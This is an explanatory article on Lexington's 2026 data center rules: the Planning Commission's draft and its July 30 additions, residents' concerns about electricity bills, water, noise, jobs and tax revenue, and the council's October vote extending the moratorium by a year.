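News reports differ on whether a data center needed an electrical substation to count as major. A substation lowers the voltage of power from transmission lines so a site can use it, and a data center drawing tens of megawatts often needs its own. Czar described the banned facilities as "larger than 50,000 square feet with one or more electrical substations," while LEX 18 mentioned only the floor area. The consultants' slide from May, which The Lexington Times reproduced, labels a substation "optional" for both size classes, so a data center over 50,000 square feet was probably major with or without a substation.

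If the draft did require a substation, a 60,000-square-foot data center without one would have met neither the major nor the minor definition. The city could probably still have refused it, because Lexington prohibits any use that a zone does not list. The draft also deleted the old wording about data processing centers, so an owner could not have relied on it.

### The case for approval and the advice to wait

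Planning staff gave four reasons for approving the draft, which LEX 18 listed:

1. It clearly defined data centers and removed outdated language from the ordinance.
2. It protected local communities by banning the largest data centers, which are the most likely to cause noise and emissions and to use a lot of energy and water.
3. It set "strict, enforceable criteria" for minor data centers, kept them in industrial areas and gave the public a chance to comment.
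4. It let businesses run server rooms in proportion to their buildings without further review.

Staff also argued that major data centers conflict with the comprehensive plan's goals for jobs and land use. They cited a projection from the Electric Power Research Institute, a utility research group, that data centers will account for 9 to 17 percent of US energy demand by 2030. (LEX 18 wrote "energy," but the projection is presumably for electricity.) A national projection is of little use for estimating how one site would affect Lexington's grid, but it helps explain why an ordinance written for quiet computer offices no longer worked.

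The Zoning Committee recommended postponing the draft, but LEX 18 did not report the committee's reasons. The commission still held its hearing on July 30 and heard about three hours of public comment, much of it from residents who wanted tighter limits or a complete ban.

The staff's third reason also met resistance within the city government. Patrick Mason, director of the Environmental Commission, presented stricter requirements at the hearing. "Vague or permissive guidelines won't work," he said, according to WEKU, and he asked for "clear, enforceable performance metrics." A requirement to submit a noise plan, for example, gives the Board of Adjustment a plan to review but doesn't set a noise level above which it must refuse approval.

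### What changed on July 30

The commission added several numbers at the end of the meeting. Snyder (2026) called this "a flurry of last-minute additions" in *Lexington planners add more restrictions for data centers*. The Lexington-Fayette Urban County Government later posted the result as the August 2026 version.

| Rule | June draft | August version |
|---|---|---|
| Largest data center allowed | 50,000 square feet | 40,000 square feet |
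| Electrical capacity | No cap | 25 MW |
| Distance from sensitive places | 1,000 feet | 1,500 feet |
| Noise | Applicants must address it | 30 decibels, 24 hours a day |
| Cooling | Applicants must address water conservation | No evaporative cooling; closed-loop systems preferred |
| Decommissioning | No plan | Applicants must submit a plan |
| Stormwater | No plan | Applicants must submit a plan |

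People kept citing the older numbers for weeks. On August 22, WUKY's *Date set for Lexington data center public meeting* (2026) still gave the size limit as 50,000 square feet, quoting Aaron Mudd of CivicLex, a local nonprofit that explains city government to residents.

A decommissioning plan sets out how an operator will clear a site when it closes, including the batteries, generators and fuel tanks. A stormwater plan covers rain runoff from roofs and pavement. Runoff matters especially in northern Fayette County, where water can pass quickly through the limestone into the Royal Springs aquifer. The aquifer had no written protections, so a stormwater plan would at least make applicants deal with runoff before building.

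### Size, power and distance

A conventional data center would reach the 40,000-square-foot floor area limit before the 25 MW cap. A hall of ordinary servers draws very roughly 100 to 200 watts per square foot, so one of that size would need only 4 to 8 MW. Reaching 25 MW would take 625 watts per square foot. The cap would therefore mostly affect buildings packed with AI chips, whose power use a floor area limit alone does not control well.

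Lexington's 25 MW cap is also substantial, equal to the average electricity use of about 17,400 Kentucky homes. Rush County (2026), in Indiana, describes its Tier 1 data centers as having less than 50,000 square feet of floor area "and/or" less than 5 MW of capacity. Lexington's power cap is five times as high and applies to a smaller building.

DartPoints' full plan would exceed both limits. Only the lower half of the range it gave for its first phase is under the cap, and the company could use less than half of its existing data hall. With 25 MW, DartPoints could run at most 125 of the 200-kilowatt racks it described in May, and fewer in practice because cooling also uses power.

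The effect of the limits would depend on how the city applied them. If they applied to each building, a company could try to put two 25 MW data centers on one campus. If the cap covered only the computers, the whole site could draw more than 25 MW. A cap on the site's total grid connection would be simpler to enforce, since the utility already meters it.

The company's lawyer, Jon Woodall, told the commission that Lexington needed a capacity limit to keep out hyperscale data centers. "That's not what we have here. That's not what we want to be," he said, according to WEKU, which did not report him proposing a specific limit.

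A capacity limit could have suited DartPoints. Its existing hall was already too large for the June draft, but a limit of 70 MW, for example, would have blocked much larger competitors without affecting its plans. Woodall had supported a capacity limit, but the one the commission added was low enough to rule out most of DartPoints' project. The commission also cut the permitted floor area.

Increasing the setback from 1,000 to 1,500 feet more than doubles the excluded area around a single building, from about 72 acres to about 162. The new distance is longer than the "almost a quarter mile" that the consultants proposed in April for separation from homes. Reports differ on what counts as a sensitive place. LEX 18 listed schools, daycares and health care facilities, while Czar and WEKU also included homes or neighborhoods. If homes are included, the rule would exclude far more of the county's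 industrial land.

### How quiet 30 decibels is

Thirty decibels is about as loud as a whisper or a quiet bedroom at night. Normal conversation is around 60. The scale is logarithmic, so a sound 10 decibels higher carries ten times the energy. Most people hear it as about twice as loud.

By comparison, Rush County limits sound at the property line to 60 decibels during the day and 45 at night. If Lexington measured in the same place, it would allow about a thirtieth of the sound energy Rush County allows at night and a thousandth of what the county allows during the day.

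Local reports on the July 30 vote do not say where Lexington would measure noise, and the location matters as much as the limit. Sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, ignoring walls, wind and terrain, so equipment that produces 54 decibels at 100 feet would produce about 30 at 1,500 feet. An operator with quiet fans and good sound walls might be able to comply if inspectors took readings at a house 1,500 feet away, but the limit could amount to a ban if they took them at a property line 100 feet from the chillers.

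Background noise is another difficulty with the 30-decibel limit. The DartPoints campus is on New Circle Road, a busy highway where the traffic alone would normally be louder than that, so an inspector could get a reading above the limit with every server switched off. To make the rule work, the city would have to count only the sound the data center adds, which is harder to measure.

It is also unclear whether the limit is an average. LEX 18 reported a "24-hour limit," which suggests it applies at every moment, while Czar wrote of 30 decibels "over a 24-hour period," which could mean a daily average. If it is an average, an operator could test a generator for an hour at nearly 44 decibels as long as the site made almost no sound for the rest of the day. The same test would violate a constant limit.

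Other local governments have addressed some of these details. The City of Tucson's *Large Scale Data Centers Code Amendment Fact Sheet* (2026) proposes decibel limits at the property line, an independent noise study with each application, and annual monitoring. Both Tucson's proposal and Rush County's rules restrict routine generator tests to weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. The Lexington commission's limit sounds much stricter, but a higher limit with a fixed measuring point would be easier to enforce. Mason had asked for clear, enforceable measures, but the commission's noise limit may be neither clear nor enforceable.

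### Cooling with less water

Evaporating a gallon of water absorbs about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. A data center running constantly at 25 MW gives off about 600,000 kilowatt-hours of heat a day. Removing all of it by evaporation would take roughly 235,000 gallons a day, about as much as 800 households use at a typical 300 gallons each. Actual use would be lower when the weather is cool enough for outside air to provide some of the cooling, but operators also need extra water to replace what they regularly flush out to prevent mineral buildup.

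A closed-loop system recirculates the same liquid past the computers. The liquid carries heat to outdoor equipment, where fans blow air across coils. On hot days, chillers provide extra cooling, much as a home air conditioner does. After the first fill, the system needs little new water, but it generally needs more electricity because fans and chillers replace evaporation. Coal and gas power plants use water to generate that extra electricity, which offsets some of the water savings.

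Because of this trade-off, the cooling rule would probably leave somewhat less power for computers under the power cap. Suppose cooling and other overhead add 10 percent to the computers' power use with evaporative cooling and 30 percent with air cooling. If the 25 MW cap covered the whole site, an operator would have about 22.7 MW for computers with evaporative cooling and 19.2 MW with air cooling. The real percentages depend on the equipment and the weather.

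It would also make the noise limit harder to meet, because air-cooled systems depend on large outdoor fans. An operator could use bigger fans that turn more slowly, or install sound barriers, but both need space and cost money. Nothing in the reports on the July 30 meeting suggests that commissioners discussed how the two rules would interact.

The commission's recommendation allows closed-loop systems or other cooling technologies only if they do not evaporate water. This is stricter than requiring a "closed loop", because a data center can have a sealed loop indoors and still send the heat to an outdoor cooling tower that evaporates water. The City of St. Louis addressed the same problem by requiring one developer to use both a closed-loop system and air-cooled chillers.

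### The dispute over the deadline

Several commissioners complained that they had not had enough time. Commissioner Frank Nickel said, "We are being rushed to make a recommendation within a 60-day period," according to Czar. Don Ament, a longtime resident, called it a "60-day rush job."

Sixty days from the council's June 9 vote was August 8. The commission's zoning hearings fell on July 30 and August 27, so July 30 was in practice its last regular chance to vote by then. That gave the commission 51 days from the council's request and 35 from the draft's publication.

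The commission was also working on rules for solar farms, which the council had sent over with the same deadline. A week earlier it had voted unanimously to recommend banning large and intermediate solar projects in agricultural zones, according to Z93 Country's *Lexington planning commission proposes ban on large-scale solar in agricultural zones* (2026). Vice Mayor Dan Wu told WUKY in August that Lexington needed more varied energy sources as demand grew, and he connected this to the data center debate. Each set of rules involved its own technical questions, and the commissioners had to settle both in one summer.

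Commissioner Frank Penn told the audience, "Don't blame us, blame the council." He pointed out that the council could change the rules or put off a decision, while the commission had to send something that day.

Councilmember Emma Curtis, a vocal opponent of data centers, objected that commissioners had already had chances to ask questions, because the draft had been public since June 25 and they had held a work session on it. She warned that if they did not send the council stricter rules, she would work to tighten the draft herself. She said she would "bust my ass" to extend the moratorium if strict enough rules were not in place by October 31.

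Curtis had a fair point about the June draft, since five weeks is enough time to read 20 pages and their main limits dated from April. But her reply doesn't cover the rules the commission added on July 30. Residents had not had a month to study the 30-decibel limit or the 25 MW cap, and the commission had little time to check whether an operator could meet all the new rules together. Her demand for stricter rules probably made this worse by encouraging commissioners to settle on new numbers the same day.

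The council could have agreed to a later deadline. The moratorium had three months left, so giving the commission another month would not have let any data center through. But it would have left the council less time to act before October 31, and the council was on summer recess when the commission met.

As Penn had said it could, the council prepared its own version of the solar farm measure after the commission's vote. The City of Lexington's *Solar Energy in Lexington* (2026) describes this version as involving conditional use permits on up to 1 percent of the county's acreage. The council scheduled the first reading for August 27 and the final one for September 10.

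The data center rules moved more slowly. According to Snyder, the council was due to receive them on August 18, and planning staff were to brief its General Government and Planning Committee on September 8. The council also called a special public hearing for October 6. After the hearing, it asked the commission to work on a separate zone for data centers instead.

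## What residents objected to and what the evidence shows

Residents filled three public meetings on data centers in Lexington between June and October 2026, and opponents dominated all of them. Good evidence supports their doubts about jobs. Their worry about electricity bills is reasonable, but Lexington's zoning can do little about it. Some of the water figures they heard describe sites many times larger than the DartPoints campus.

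### The three meetings

The city held a forum at the Lyric Theatre on June 15, six days after the council passed the moratorium. A speaker asked people to raise their hands if they opposed all data center construction in Lexington, and the crowd applauded and cheered, LEX 18 reported. Several residents addressed city and state lawmakers, and none of those residents supported data centers, according to WUKY's *Lexington community pushes back against data center developments* (2026).

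Noah Cornett, who leads the local chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America, wanted more than a pause. "Simply regulating use to be less painful or less dangerous is not sufficient," he said, according to WEKU. He called opposition to data centers a "truly bipartisan issue." Another resident, Daniel Morgan, feared that badly managed wastewater would hurt the region's horses and bourbon. Others objected to noise and utility bills.

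Council members were less united than the audience. Emma Curtis hoped Lexington could be "a community that kills data centers" and said no constituent had told her they wanted a data center. At-large member James Brown had received no supportive messages either, but he told WUKY he was keeping an open mind. He had recently visited a community with data centers, where people described benefits that were "mostly revenue-related."

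At the Planning Commission's hearing on July 30, some residents asked for stronger restrictions and others for an outright ban, WEKU reported. It quoted only one person from the industry's side, DartPoints' lawyer, Jon Woodall.

Dozens of people spoke at the council's October 6 hearing, according to the Lexington-Fayette Urban County Government. A photograph in *Lexington on track to extend data center moratorium* (James, 2026) shows part of the crowd in an overflow area outside the council chambers. James described the residents' opposition as strong. The council took its first votes toward extending the moratorium that night.

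### A ban or strict limits

Opponents differed on whether to ban data centers or regulate them. Cornett's permanent halt would keep out every data center, including a small one for a local bank. At the Lyric, Ashley Wilmes of the Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental group, presented a model ordinance that covers where data centers can go, how companies must design them and how much energy they can use.

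An online petition started on July 10, *NO AI Data Center! Protect Lexington*, asks the city to prohibit "all hyper-scale, AI, and/or high-density computing" at both existing and new sites. That would rule out the server racks of up to 200 kilowatts that DartPoints described in May, but it would still allow a conventional data center. The petition page shows the number 284, apparently the signature count.

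In June, the city also opened an online portal with a discussion forum and a board where residents could post digital sticky notes about benefits, concerns and possible locations (WUKY, *Lexington opens online portal to gather residents' opinions on data centers*, 2026). A separate survey has closed. The city's data center page listed no results when staff last updated it on November 5.

The meetings are good evidence that many people feel strongly about data centers, but they don't measure public opinion across Fayette County, which has more than 320,000 people. People who attend hearings usually care a lot about the subject, and someone who mildly favors a data center has little reason to go. Anyone there who did favor one might also have hesitated to say so in front of a cheering crowd. Only a poll of randomly chosen residents, with separate questions about small and large data centers,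 could show how many people agree with the objectors.

### Electricity bills

Mayor Linda Gorton and many residents worried that data centers would raise everyone's electricity bills. Whether they do depends mostly on who pays for the new power plants and lines.

Kentucky's Public Service Commission sets the rates charged by Kentucky Utilities (KU), which supplies Lexington's electricity. The rates cover the costs the commission judges prudent, plus an approved return for investors. When KU builds a power plant, the cost goes into its rate base, the pool of investment on which it earns that return, and customers pay off the plant's cost over 20 to 40 years. KU must also serve any customer in its territory who meets its connection requirements, so it can't turn away a data center for being a risky customer. *Data Centers in Kentucky* (2026), a report by the Kentucky Energy Planning and Inventory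 Commission, an independent state agency, describes this system.

A new data center can raise or lower other customers' bills. Suppose KU spends an extra $10 million a year on plants and equipment to serve one. If the data center contributes $12 million a year toward those costs, the extra $2 million helps pay for the rest of the system, and other customers can pay less. If it contributes only $8 million, other customers have to make up the remaining $2 million, or $4 a year each if spread evenly over 500,000 customers.

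The bigger danger is that KU builds a plant for a data center that never opens, or that closes long before customers have paid off the plant. In *Questions Grow About Who Will Pay the Cost for Big Data Centers* (Kentucky Center for Economic Policy), Martin (2026) argues that households would then have to pay. Martin points out that utilities have a reason to overbuild because they earn a return on what they build. A utility could also offer a data center a rate below the cost of serving it and later ask other customers to cover the difference.

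Martin's warning is somewhat too strong, because the PSC can make shareholders absorb part of the loss. It did this with Trimble County 1, a power plant that KU's sister company, Louisville Gas and Electric (LG&E), won permission to build in 1978. By the time the plant opened in 1990, demand had grown less than LG&E had forecast, and the PSC kept 25 percent of the cost out of customers' rates. But customers still paid for the other 75 percent, and EPIC notes that the PSC has rarely used this power. In October 2025, the PSC let LG&E and KU build two 645 MW gas plants on the condition that the companies not go ahead if the expected demand fails to appear.

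A special tariff, which sets prices and terms for one type of customer, can protect households before anything is built. The PSC approved one in October 2025 for East Kentucky Power Cooperative, which supplies rural electric cooperatives. It applies to data centers of 15 MW or more, with tougher requirements above 250 MW. Each developer must pay application fees, put up collateral that rises with the size of the project, and sign a contract that the PSC has approved. If the developer abandons the project, the cooperative can use the collateral to cover money already spent.

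A 25 MW data center would be large enough for that tariff, but the tariff doesn't apply to KU's customers. In Lexington, similar protection would have to come from KU's own tariffs or from a special contract. Neither of DartPoints' news releases mentions a signed power contract. In a guide for officials published alongside its longer report, EPIC suggests asking for a signed agreement that the data center will pay for any substations, lines or generation built for it.

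In 2026, state legislators considered writing such protections into law. Martin describes a bill that would have required data centers to pay upfront for grid upgrades and sign long-term contracts. The House passed it 90-8, but it stalled in the Senate. Its sponsor said that Google, Meta, Amazon and the state's electric cooperatives supported it, while LG&E and KU remained critical.

EPIC is more optimistic about data centers than Martin is. Its director, Eric King, said that Kentucky could have growth while "existing customers remain protected," according to Hoptown Chronicle's *Data center investment, ratepayer protections can both happen, state report argues*. But the two largely agree that the rules have to come before construction. EPIC's reason is that the PSC has few ways to reassign a cost once it is in the rate base. It contrasts Ohio, which set cost rules early, with Virginia, which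 did not. Proposals in Virginia would raise household bills by $14 to $37 a month by 2040. EPIC attributes this partly to data centers, but also to Virginia's renewable energy requirements and its rules letting some large customers buy power elsewhere.

The DartPoints campus would add little to this problem by itself. At 70 MW, it would account for 2 percent of the roughly 3,500 MW that LG&E and KU's likely data center projects need combined, and at 25 MW, 0.7 percent. It already has its own substation, and DartPoints said in July that it needed no new transmission lines, so most of any extra cost would come from generating the power.

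KU also charges households the same rates across its territory, so a badly designed deal in another county could raise bills in Lexington even if Fayette County banned data centers completely. The risk of higher bills is therefore a good argument for state rules and a tough KU contract, but a weak one for a local ban. The city could still ask applicants for evidence that a new data center won't shift costs to existing customers, which Louisville's planners have proposed requiring, according to WDRB.

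### Water

One figure raised in the June debate was 5 million gallons of water a day, which WUKY gave as the most a large data center needs for cooling. That figure is far too high for the Lexmark site.

The Kansas Department of Commerce (2026), which recruits businesses to that state, says a 100 MW data center with evaporative cooling uses roughly 530,000 gallons of water a day. That is about 5,300 gallons per megawatt. At that rate, a data center would have to draw more than 900 MW to use 5 million gallons a day.

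| Data center with evaporative cooling | Water per day | Equivalent households at 300 gallons a day |
|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | about 133,000 gallons | about 440 |
| 70 MW | about 371,000 gallons | about 1,240 |
| 100 MW | about 530,000 gallons | about 1,770 |

These are still large amounts for one customer. They were calculated as if water use rose in proportion to power, which is only roughly true. The figure for 25 MW is also well below the 235,000 gallons a day needed to remove all the heat by evaporation.

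DartPoints doesn't plan to rely on ordinary evaporative cooling. In May it described its system as "closed-loop, low-water-use heat rejection," and in July it promised closed-loop cooling that "minimizes water consumption." Heat rejection is the last step, when the equipment releases heat outdoors, and a "low-water-use" system may still use some water for it. A system with a sealed indoor loop and some outdoor evaporation could fit both descriptions but violate the Planning Commission's proposed ban on evaporative cooling.

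The Kansas agency estimates that closed-loop cooling can reduce freshwater use by "up to 70%." Even with a 70% reduction, a 70 MW campus would use about 111,000 gallons a day, as much as 370 households. A fully air-cooled system would use much less. DartPoints has not published an estimate in gallons for Lexington. An estimate for the hottest day of the year would be more useful to residents than the term "closed-loop."

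Morgan's objection at the Lyric was about wastewater, a separate issue. Water flushed from evaporative systems contains concentrated minerals and chemicals added to prevent corrosion and bacteria, so it needs treatment. A closed system with no evaporation has little to flush, so the commission's cooling rule would remove most of this problem too. Leaks and maintenance would remain concerns, and a permit could require the operator to test and collect old coolant instead of sending it down a drain.

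Wilmes told the audience at the Lyric that closed-loop systems "use more energy," so residents may have to choose between minimizing water use and minimizing power use.

### Noise

Data centers can be noisy to live near, mostly because of their cooling equipment and backup generators. A one-page summary from the Kansas Department of Commerce compares the noise to that of industrial cooling equipment at other kinds of sites. That comparison is fair for the type of machine but leaves out the hours. A factory may close at night, but a data center's fans keep running when background noise is lower and people are trying to sleep.

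DartPoints promised improvements "designed to reduce noise" and said it would place equipment according to "standard practices." It gave no decibel level for the equipment or at the nearest homes, so the promise is hard to check.

Expanding the site from 20 MW to 70 MW would make it about 5 decibels louder (10 × log 3.5), if noise rises in proportion to the number of identical fans. People would notice the increase, but most would not hear it as twice as loud. It would be like moving from 1,500 feet away to about 800. Better equipment or sound walls could cancel out the increase, while installing noisier chillers than the site had before could make it much worse.

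The existing building would reduce the noise only a little, because thick walls can contain server noise but the chillers and generators normally stand outside or on the roof. The busy road beside the campus would mask some of the sound during the day and less late at night.

The petition also lists "infra-sound" and vibrations. Infrasound is sound too low for most people to hear, below about 20 hertz. Large fans and diesel engines can produce some of it, along with an audible low hum that passes through walls more easily than high-pitched noise. Annoyance and lost sleep from audible noise are much better established than harm from infrasound. However, ordinary noise limits handle the low hum poorly because standard decibel readings give low frequencies less weight. Lexington could set a separate limit for low frequencies to address this.

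### Fuel, emissions and heat

A data center's local air pollution comes mostly from its backup generators, which run during power failures and regular tests. Their yearly emissions are usually small compared with those of a power plant, but testing many diesel generators at once can bother people nearby.

Fuel storage is a separate concern. Tier III is the usual reliability standard for commercial colocation, and according to EPIC it requires enough fuel on site to run for 72 hours. A diesel generator burns very roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so a 25 MW data center would need about 126,000 gallons, or around 14 tanker trucks, and a 70 MW one would need about 353,000 gallons. DartPoints has not published its generator plans, and the campus may already have some tanks from IBM's time. Runoff can pass quickly through the county's limestone, so a large diesel leak could be more serious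 than a leak from a sealed cooling loop. Double-walled tanks and leak detectors reduce the risk, and the city could require both.

Much more pollution would come from generating the electricity. A data center drawing a constant 25 MW would cause about 175,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide emissions a year, roughly as much as 38,000 typical cars. This assumes that each megawatt-hour releases around 0.8 metric tons, a plausible figure for Kentucky's coal-heavy grid. Lexington's zoning can reduce these emissions by limiting how much power a data center draws, but if the company builds in another coal-dependent area instead, the emissions will occur there.

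WUKY also listed the concern that data centers delay the closing of coal and gas plants. In November 2023 the PSC refused to let LG&E and KU close two coal units, Ghent 2 and Brown 3. That decision is weak evidence that data centers have kept coal plants open, because it came before the legislature passed its data center tax breaks and before most of the current proposals. But it does show that the state can stop utilities from closing plants, and rising demand gives the PSC another reason to do so.

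The list of concerns also included PFAS, a large family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals. Manufacturers use some of them to make chips, and some refrigerants and fire suppressants contain them. A data center that contains PFAS may not release them into the air or groundwater, and the amount of any release would depend on the equipment and any leaks. Many liquid-cooled servers use a mix of water and glycol, neither of which is a PFAS. The city could reasonably ask an applicant to list the refrigerants, coolants and fire suppressants it plans to use.

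Wilmes also said that waste heat warms the area around a data center. Nearly all the power becomes heat, so 25 MW spread over the 29.5-acre campus comes to about 210 watts per square meter, slightly more than Lexington's year-round average sunlight, counting nights. At 70 MW, it would be about three times the sunlight. Fans blow the heat upward and the wind spreads it, but the immediate neighbors might feel a difference on a still day. Over the whole county, 25 MW averages about 0.03 watts per square meter, far too little to notice.

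People at the forum also wondered whether the fire department had the training, equipment and water to handle an emergency at a massive data center, according to LEX 18. The question applies to smaller sites too, because large batteries can burn for hours and reignite. The Board of Adjustment must already find that fire protection is adequate before it grants a conditional use permit, but that check helps only if the city requires such a permit for the site.

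### Jobs

The evidence supports Gorton's doubts about jobs. Martin writes that a project can create 1,000 to 10,000 temporary construction jobs, depending on its size, but comparatively few permanent ones. Martin is discussing hyperscale projects, so refitting an existing building in Lexington would probably need fewer construction workers.

DartPoints has not said how many permanent jobs the campus would create, but the number can be roughly estimated from how data centers operate. Staffing one position around the clock takes about five people, counting vacations and sick days. If the campus needed six technicians and guards on duty at all times, it would employ about 30 of them, plus some managers and daytime staff. The number doesn't rise much with power use, because a technician can look after a 200-kilowatt rack about as easily as a 10-kilowatt one. The jobs can pay well, but a factory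 or office complex of 343,000 square feet could employ hundreds of people.

Martin also cites a Brookings study that found job gains elsewhere in the local economy around hyperscale data centers, which cloud and AI companies build for their own use, but not around colocation centers, which are DartPoints' main business. The company's assurance that it is not building a hyperscale campus may have calmed some worries about noise and power, but it also means the project is the type with the weaker record on jobs.

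Data centers create some jobs, mostly during construction, so Katie Mullen overstated her case when she told the Planning Commission that they "aren't creating jobs." DartPoints said it would hire Kentucky contractors and suppliers "whenever practical" and was exploring preferred access for Lexington businesses that want to use the site. A nearby data center can give a local company a faster connection and let its staff visit their own servers, though most businesses can already rent computing power from far away.

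### Tax revenue

The industry's best local argument is that data centers pay a lot of tax and need few services. A large data center adds no children to the schools and little traffic after construction. NetChoice's *Hyperscale Data Centers Could Deliver Hundreds of Millions in Tax Revenue* (2026) makes this case for Kentucky. NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, calls the research behind its figures independent, but it hired the Lexington consultancy that did the work, as Commonwealth Economics (2026) states in its introduction. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but the firm studied proposed hyperscale campuses, so its totals are of little use in judging a 25 MW site.

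NetChoice is right that equipment can matter more than land for tax revenue. It gives a tax rate of 45 cents per $100 on equipment and about 10 or 11 cents on real estate. These appear to be state rates, with local taxes on top. At those rates, servers worth $100 million would bring in $450,000 a year, about four times as much as a building of the same value. Servers lose value quickly, so the tax would shrink each year until the operator replaced them. NetChoice counts those replacements as a benefit, which they would be if the operator kept buying new equipment.

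Data centers also generate tax revenue through the electricity they buy. At an assumed price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 25 MW data center running constantly would spend about $15 million a year on power. Kentucky's 6 percent sales tax on that would be about $920,000. School districts can also tax utility bills at up to 3 percent, which would add as much as $460,000.

DartPoints said it expects to pay roughly $2 million a year in property tax, which would support services including Fayette County Public Schools. That revenue would be useful, but even the full amount, part of which would go to the schools, would equal only about a quarter of 1 percent of the city government's $847 million budget. The estimate is for the campus after its redevelopment, so a version limited to 25 MW might pay much less.

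Local governments may collect less than developers predict. News From The States reported that a developer in Hancock County estimated a much larger project would bring in more than $22 million in local tax revenue in its first year. Jason Bailey, who directs the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, warned that companies could use older tax breaks in Kentucky law to avoid much of that tax. He saw a "huge risk" that a court would take away most of the promised benefits. Lexington could reduce this risk by asking DartPoints for a binding agreement on minimum payments.

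The state's sales tax exemption could easily cost Kentuckians as a whole more than the local gain. A company that bought $450 million of exempt equipment would save $27 million in state tax, which is more than DartPoints expects to pay in 13 years of property tax. Martin reports that Georgia's exemption cost the state $433 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and that state auditors found 70 percent of the projects would have come anyway. Virginia's tax breaks cost over $1.6 billion a year and return an estimated 48 cents in state revenue per dollar. These figures are a strong argument against the exemption, but a weaker one against a data center that doesn't claim it. DartPoints has not said whether it will.

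### Objections to AI itself

Some residents would object to an AI data center even if it were silent and used no water. Mullen told the commission that AI and data centers take people's land, ideas, art and work while "funneling profits to the top." On this view, Lexington would supply land and power to an industry that harms artists and workers, while a few wealthy people and developers benefited. The petition also asks the city to prohibit AI computing at sites of any size.

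Zoning is a poor tool for banning AI. It controls how people use land and how that use affects the neighbors, who can't tell from outside whether a server is running a chatbot or storing hospital records. The same server can do both on the same day. At a colocation center, the landlord may not know either, because customers run their own equipment. To enforce a ban, the city would have to inspect private computing work, and it has neither the staff nor an obvious legal power to do that.

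Turning DartPoints away also would not noticeably reduce AI use, even in Lexington, because residents would still reach the same services through data centers elsewhere. An opponent could reply that although one refusal has little effect, hundreds would make AI companies pay more for land and power and grow more slowly. That strategy is coherent, but it depends on what many other places do, and Lexington would give up its share of the tax revenue whether or not it worked.

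The council could get closer to what the petitioners want by regulating power use instead of AI. A cap of 10 MW, for example, would allow a conventional 40,000-square-foot data center while limiting an AI operator to fewer than 50 of the densest racks that DartPoints described. But a cap that low would also restrict a University of Kentucky spinoff that wanted to train its own large models.

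## The October hearing and the vote to extend the moratorium

The council held a public hearing on October 6, 2026, and extended the moratorium by a year on October 8, 23 days before it would have expired. It had received the Planning Commission's draft rules in August but never adopted them, and after the hearing it started on a different approach.

### From the August draft to the October hearing

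The commission's recommendations were due to reach the council on August 18. Before the council had the draft, LEX 18 noted in its report on the commission's vote that the moratorium "can be extended."

On August 18, the council had 74 days left to act. The commission had already held its required hearing on the draft, so the council could have gone straight to its two readings. Instead, it scheduled a staff briefing for September and a special public meeting for October 6, 49 days into that period.

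The October meeting was optional. Liz Sheehan, who sponsored the review of the data center rules, described it to WUKY (2026) as a chance for the council to hear residents' questions and concerns directly. The turnout in July probably made it hard for the council to skip the meeting. "We don't usually see this many young people," planning director Jim Duncan told LEX 18 after the commission's hearing. He was struck that they cared so much about something that wasn't being built next door.

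The late hearing left little time to pass the draft. The council could have given it a first reading on October 8 and a final vote on October 22, nine days before the moratorium expired. But a material change at the second reading would have required a new first reading, so members who wanted to clarify the noise limit or tighten the rules had very little opportunity to do so.

If the moratorium had expired without new rules, city staff would have had to accept applications under the old ordinance. In July, Emma Curtis promised to fight for an extension if strict enough rules were not in place by October 31. By early October, the council had not passed any data center rules.

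Vice Mayor Dan Wu had said in August that he was among the residents "opposed to hyperscale data centers," citing their energy use, the strain on the grid and utility bills, WUKY reported. The commission's draft would have kept hyperscale data centers out by limiting floor area and power, so Wu's objection was not by itself a reason to wait another year. Curtis wanted to keep all data centers out of Lexington.

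The day before the hearing, James (2026) wrote in *Concerns about data centers?* that the council was still weighing which kinds of data centers to allow in Fayette County.

### The votes on October 6, 8 and 22

Dozens of people spoke on October 6, most of them against data centers. The council then voted unanimously to advance three measures: the extension, the removal of the old permitted use from several zones, and a request that the Planning Commission work on a separate data center zone.

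| Measure | October 6 | October 8 | October 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the moratorium | Advanced | First and second readings; passed 11-0 | |
| Removal of "computer and data processing centers" as a principal use | Advanced | First reading | Second reading; approved unanimously |
| Referral of a data center zone to the Planning Commission | Advanced | First reading | Second reading; approved unanimously |

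The dates are easy to confuse. The Lexington-Fayette Urban County Government writes that members "voted to extend the moratorium" after the hearing, but that vote only advanced the measure. James called the vote one of the "first steps." The headline on Czar's report about the October 22 meeting also mentions the extension, which had passed two weeks earlier.

Sources also differ on what kind of measure the extension was. *After packed public hearing, Lexington council to consider extending data center moratorium* (Snyder, 2026) called it an ordinance, while the city's document list has it as an approved council resolution, like the original moratorium.

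### Why the council hurried only the extension

As of October 7, the extension was on the next day's agenda only for a first reading, according to Snyder. On the ordinary schedule, the final vote would have been on October 22, along with the other two measures. That was still before the moratorium would have lapsed, so the council did not need to suspend its rules to keep it in effect.

Voting early was safer than waiting, though. If members had substantially amended the extension on October 22, or too few had attended, the council would have had nine days to arrange another vote.

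With the moratorium in force, the other two measures were also less urgent, because nobody could take advantage of the old wording during the two weeks before the second readings. In *Lexington city council fast-tracks action to prohibit data center development*, Snyder (2026) described the remaining measures as a restart of the city's approach to regulation, and a restart had no natural deadline in October.

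The council had also suspended its rules to pass the original moratorium in June. Skipping the wait between readings mattered less in October, because residents had spoken at length about data centers two days before the vote.

### The 11-0 vote

The council voted 11–0 to extend the moratorium for one year, with four of its 15 members not voting. LEX 18's *Lexington Urban County Council unanimously extends data center moratorium for one year* (2026) correctly describes the vote as unanimous. The Lexington-Fayette Urban County Government gives the tally but doesn't name the four members or explain why they didn't vote.

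Their absence would have mattered if anyone had objected to the faster schedule. Suspending the rules probably took ten votes, so two of the 11 members voting could have blocked it and pushed the final vote to October 22. They could not have defeated the extension itself, because the other nine would have outvoted them.

The four missing votes are weak evidence of disagreement. The council's decisions on October 6 and October 22 were also unanimous, so no member voted against any of the three measures at any stage. At-large member James Brown said in June that he was keeping an open mind about data centers. A member with that view could support a longer pause because it postpones the decision on whether to allow them.

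### What the extension changes

The end date is the only change the city describes. The moratorium still covers permits, development plans and zone changes throughout Fayette County, and the city mentions no new exemption for small data centers, existing buildings or the DartPoints campus.

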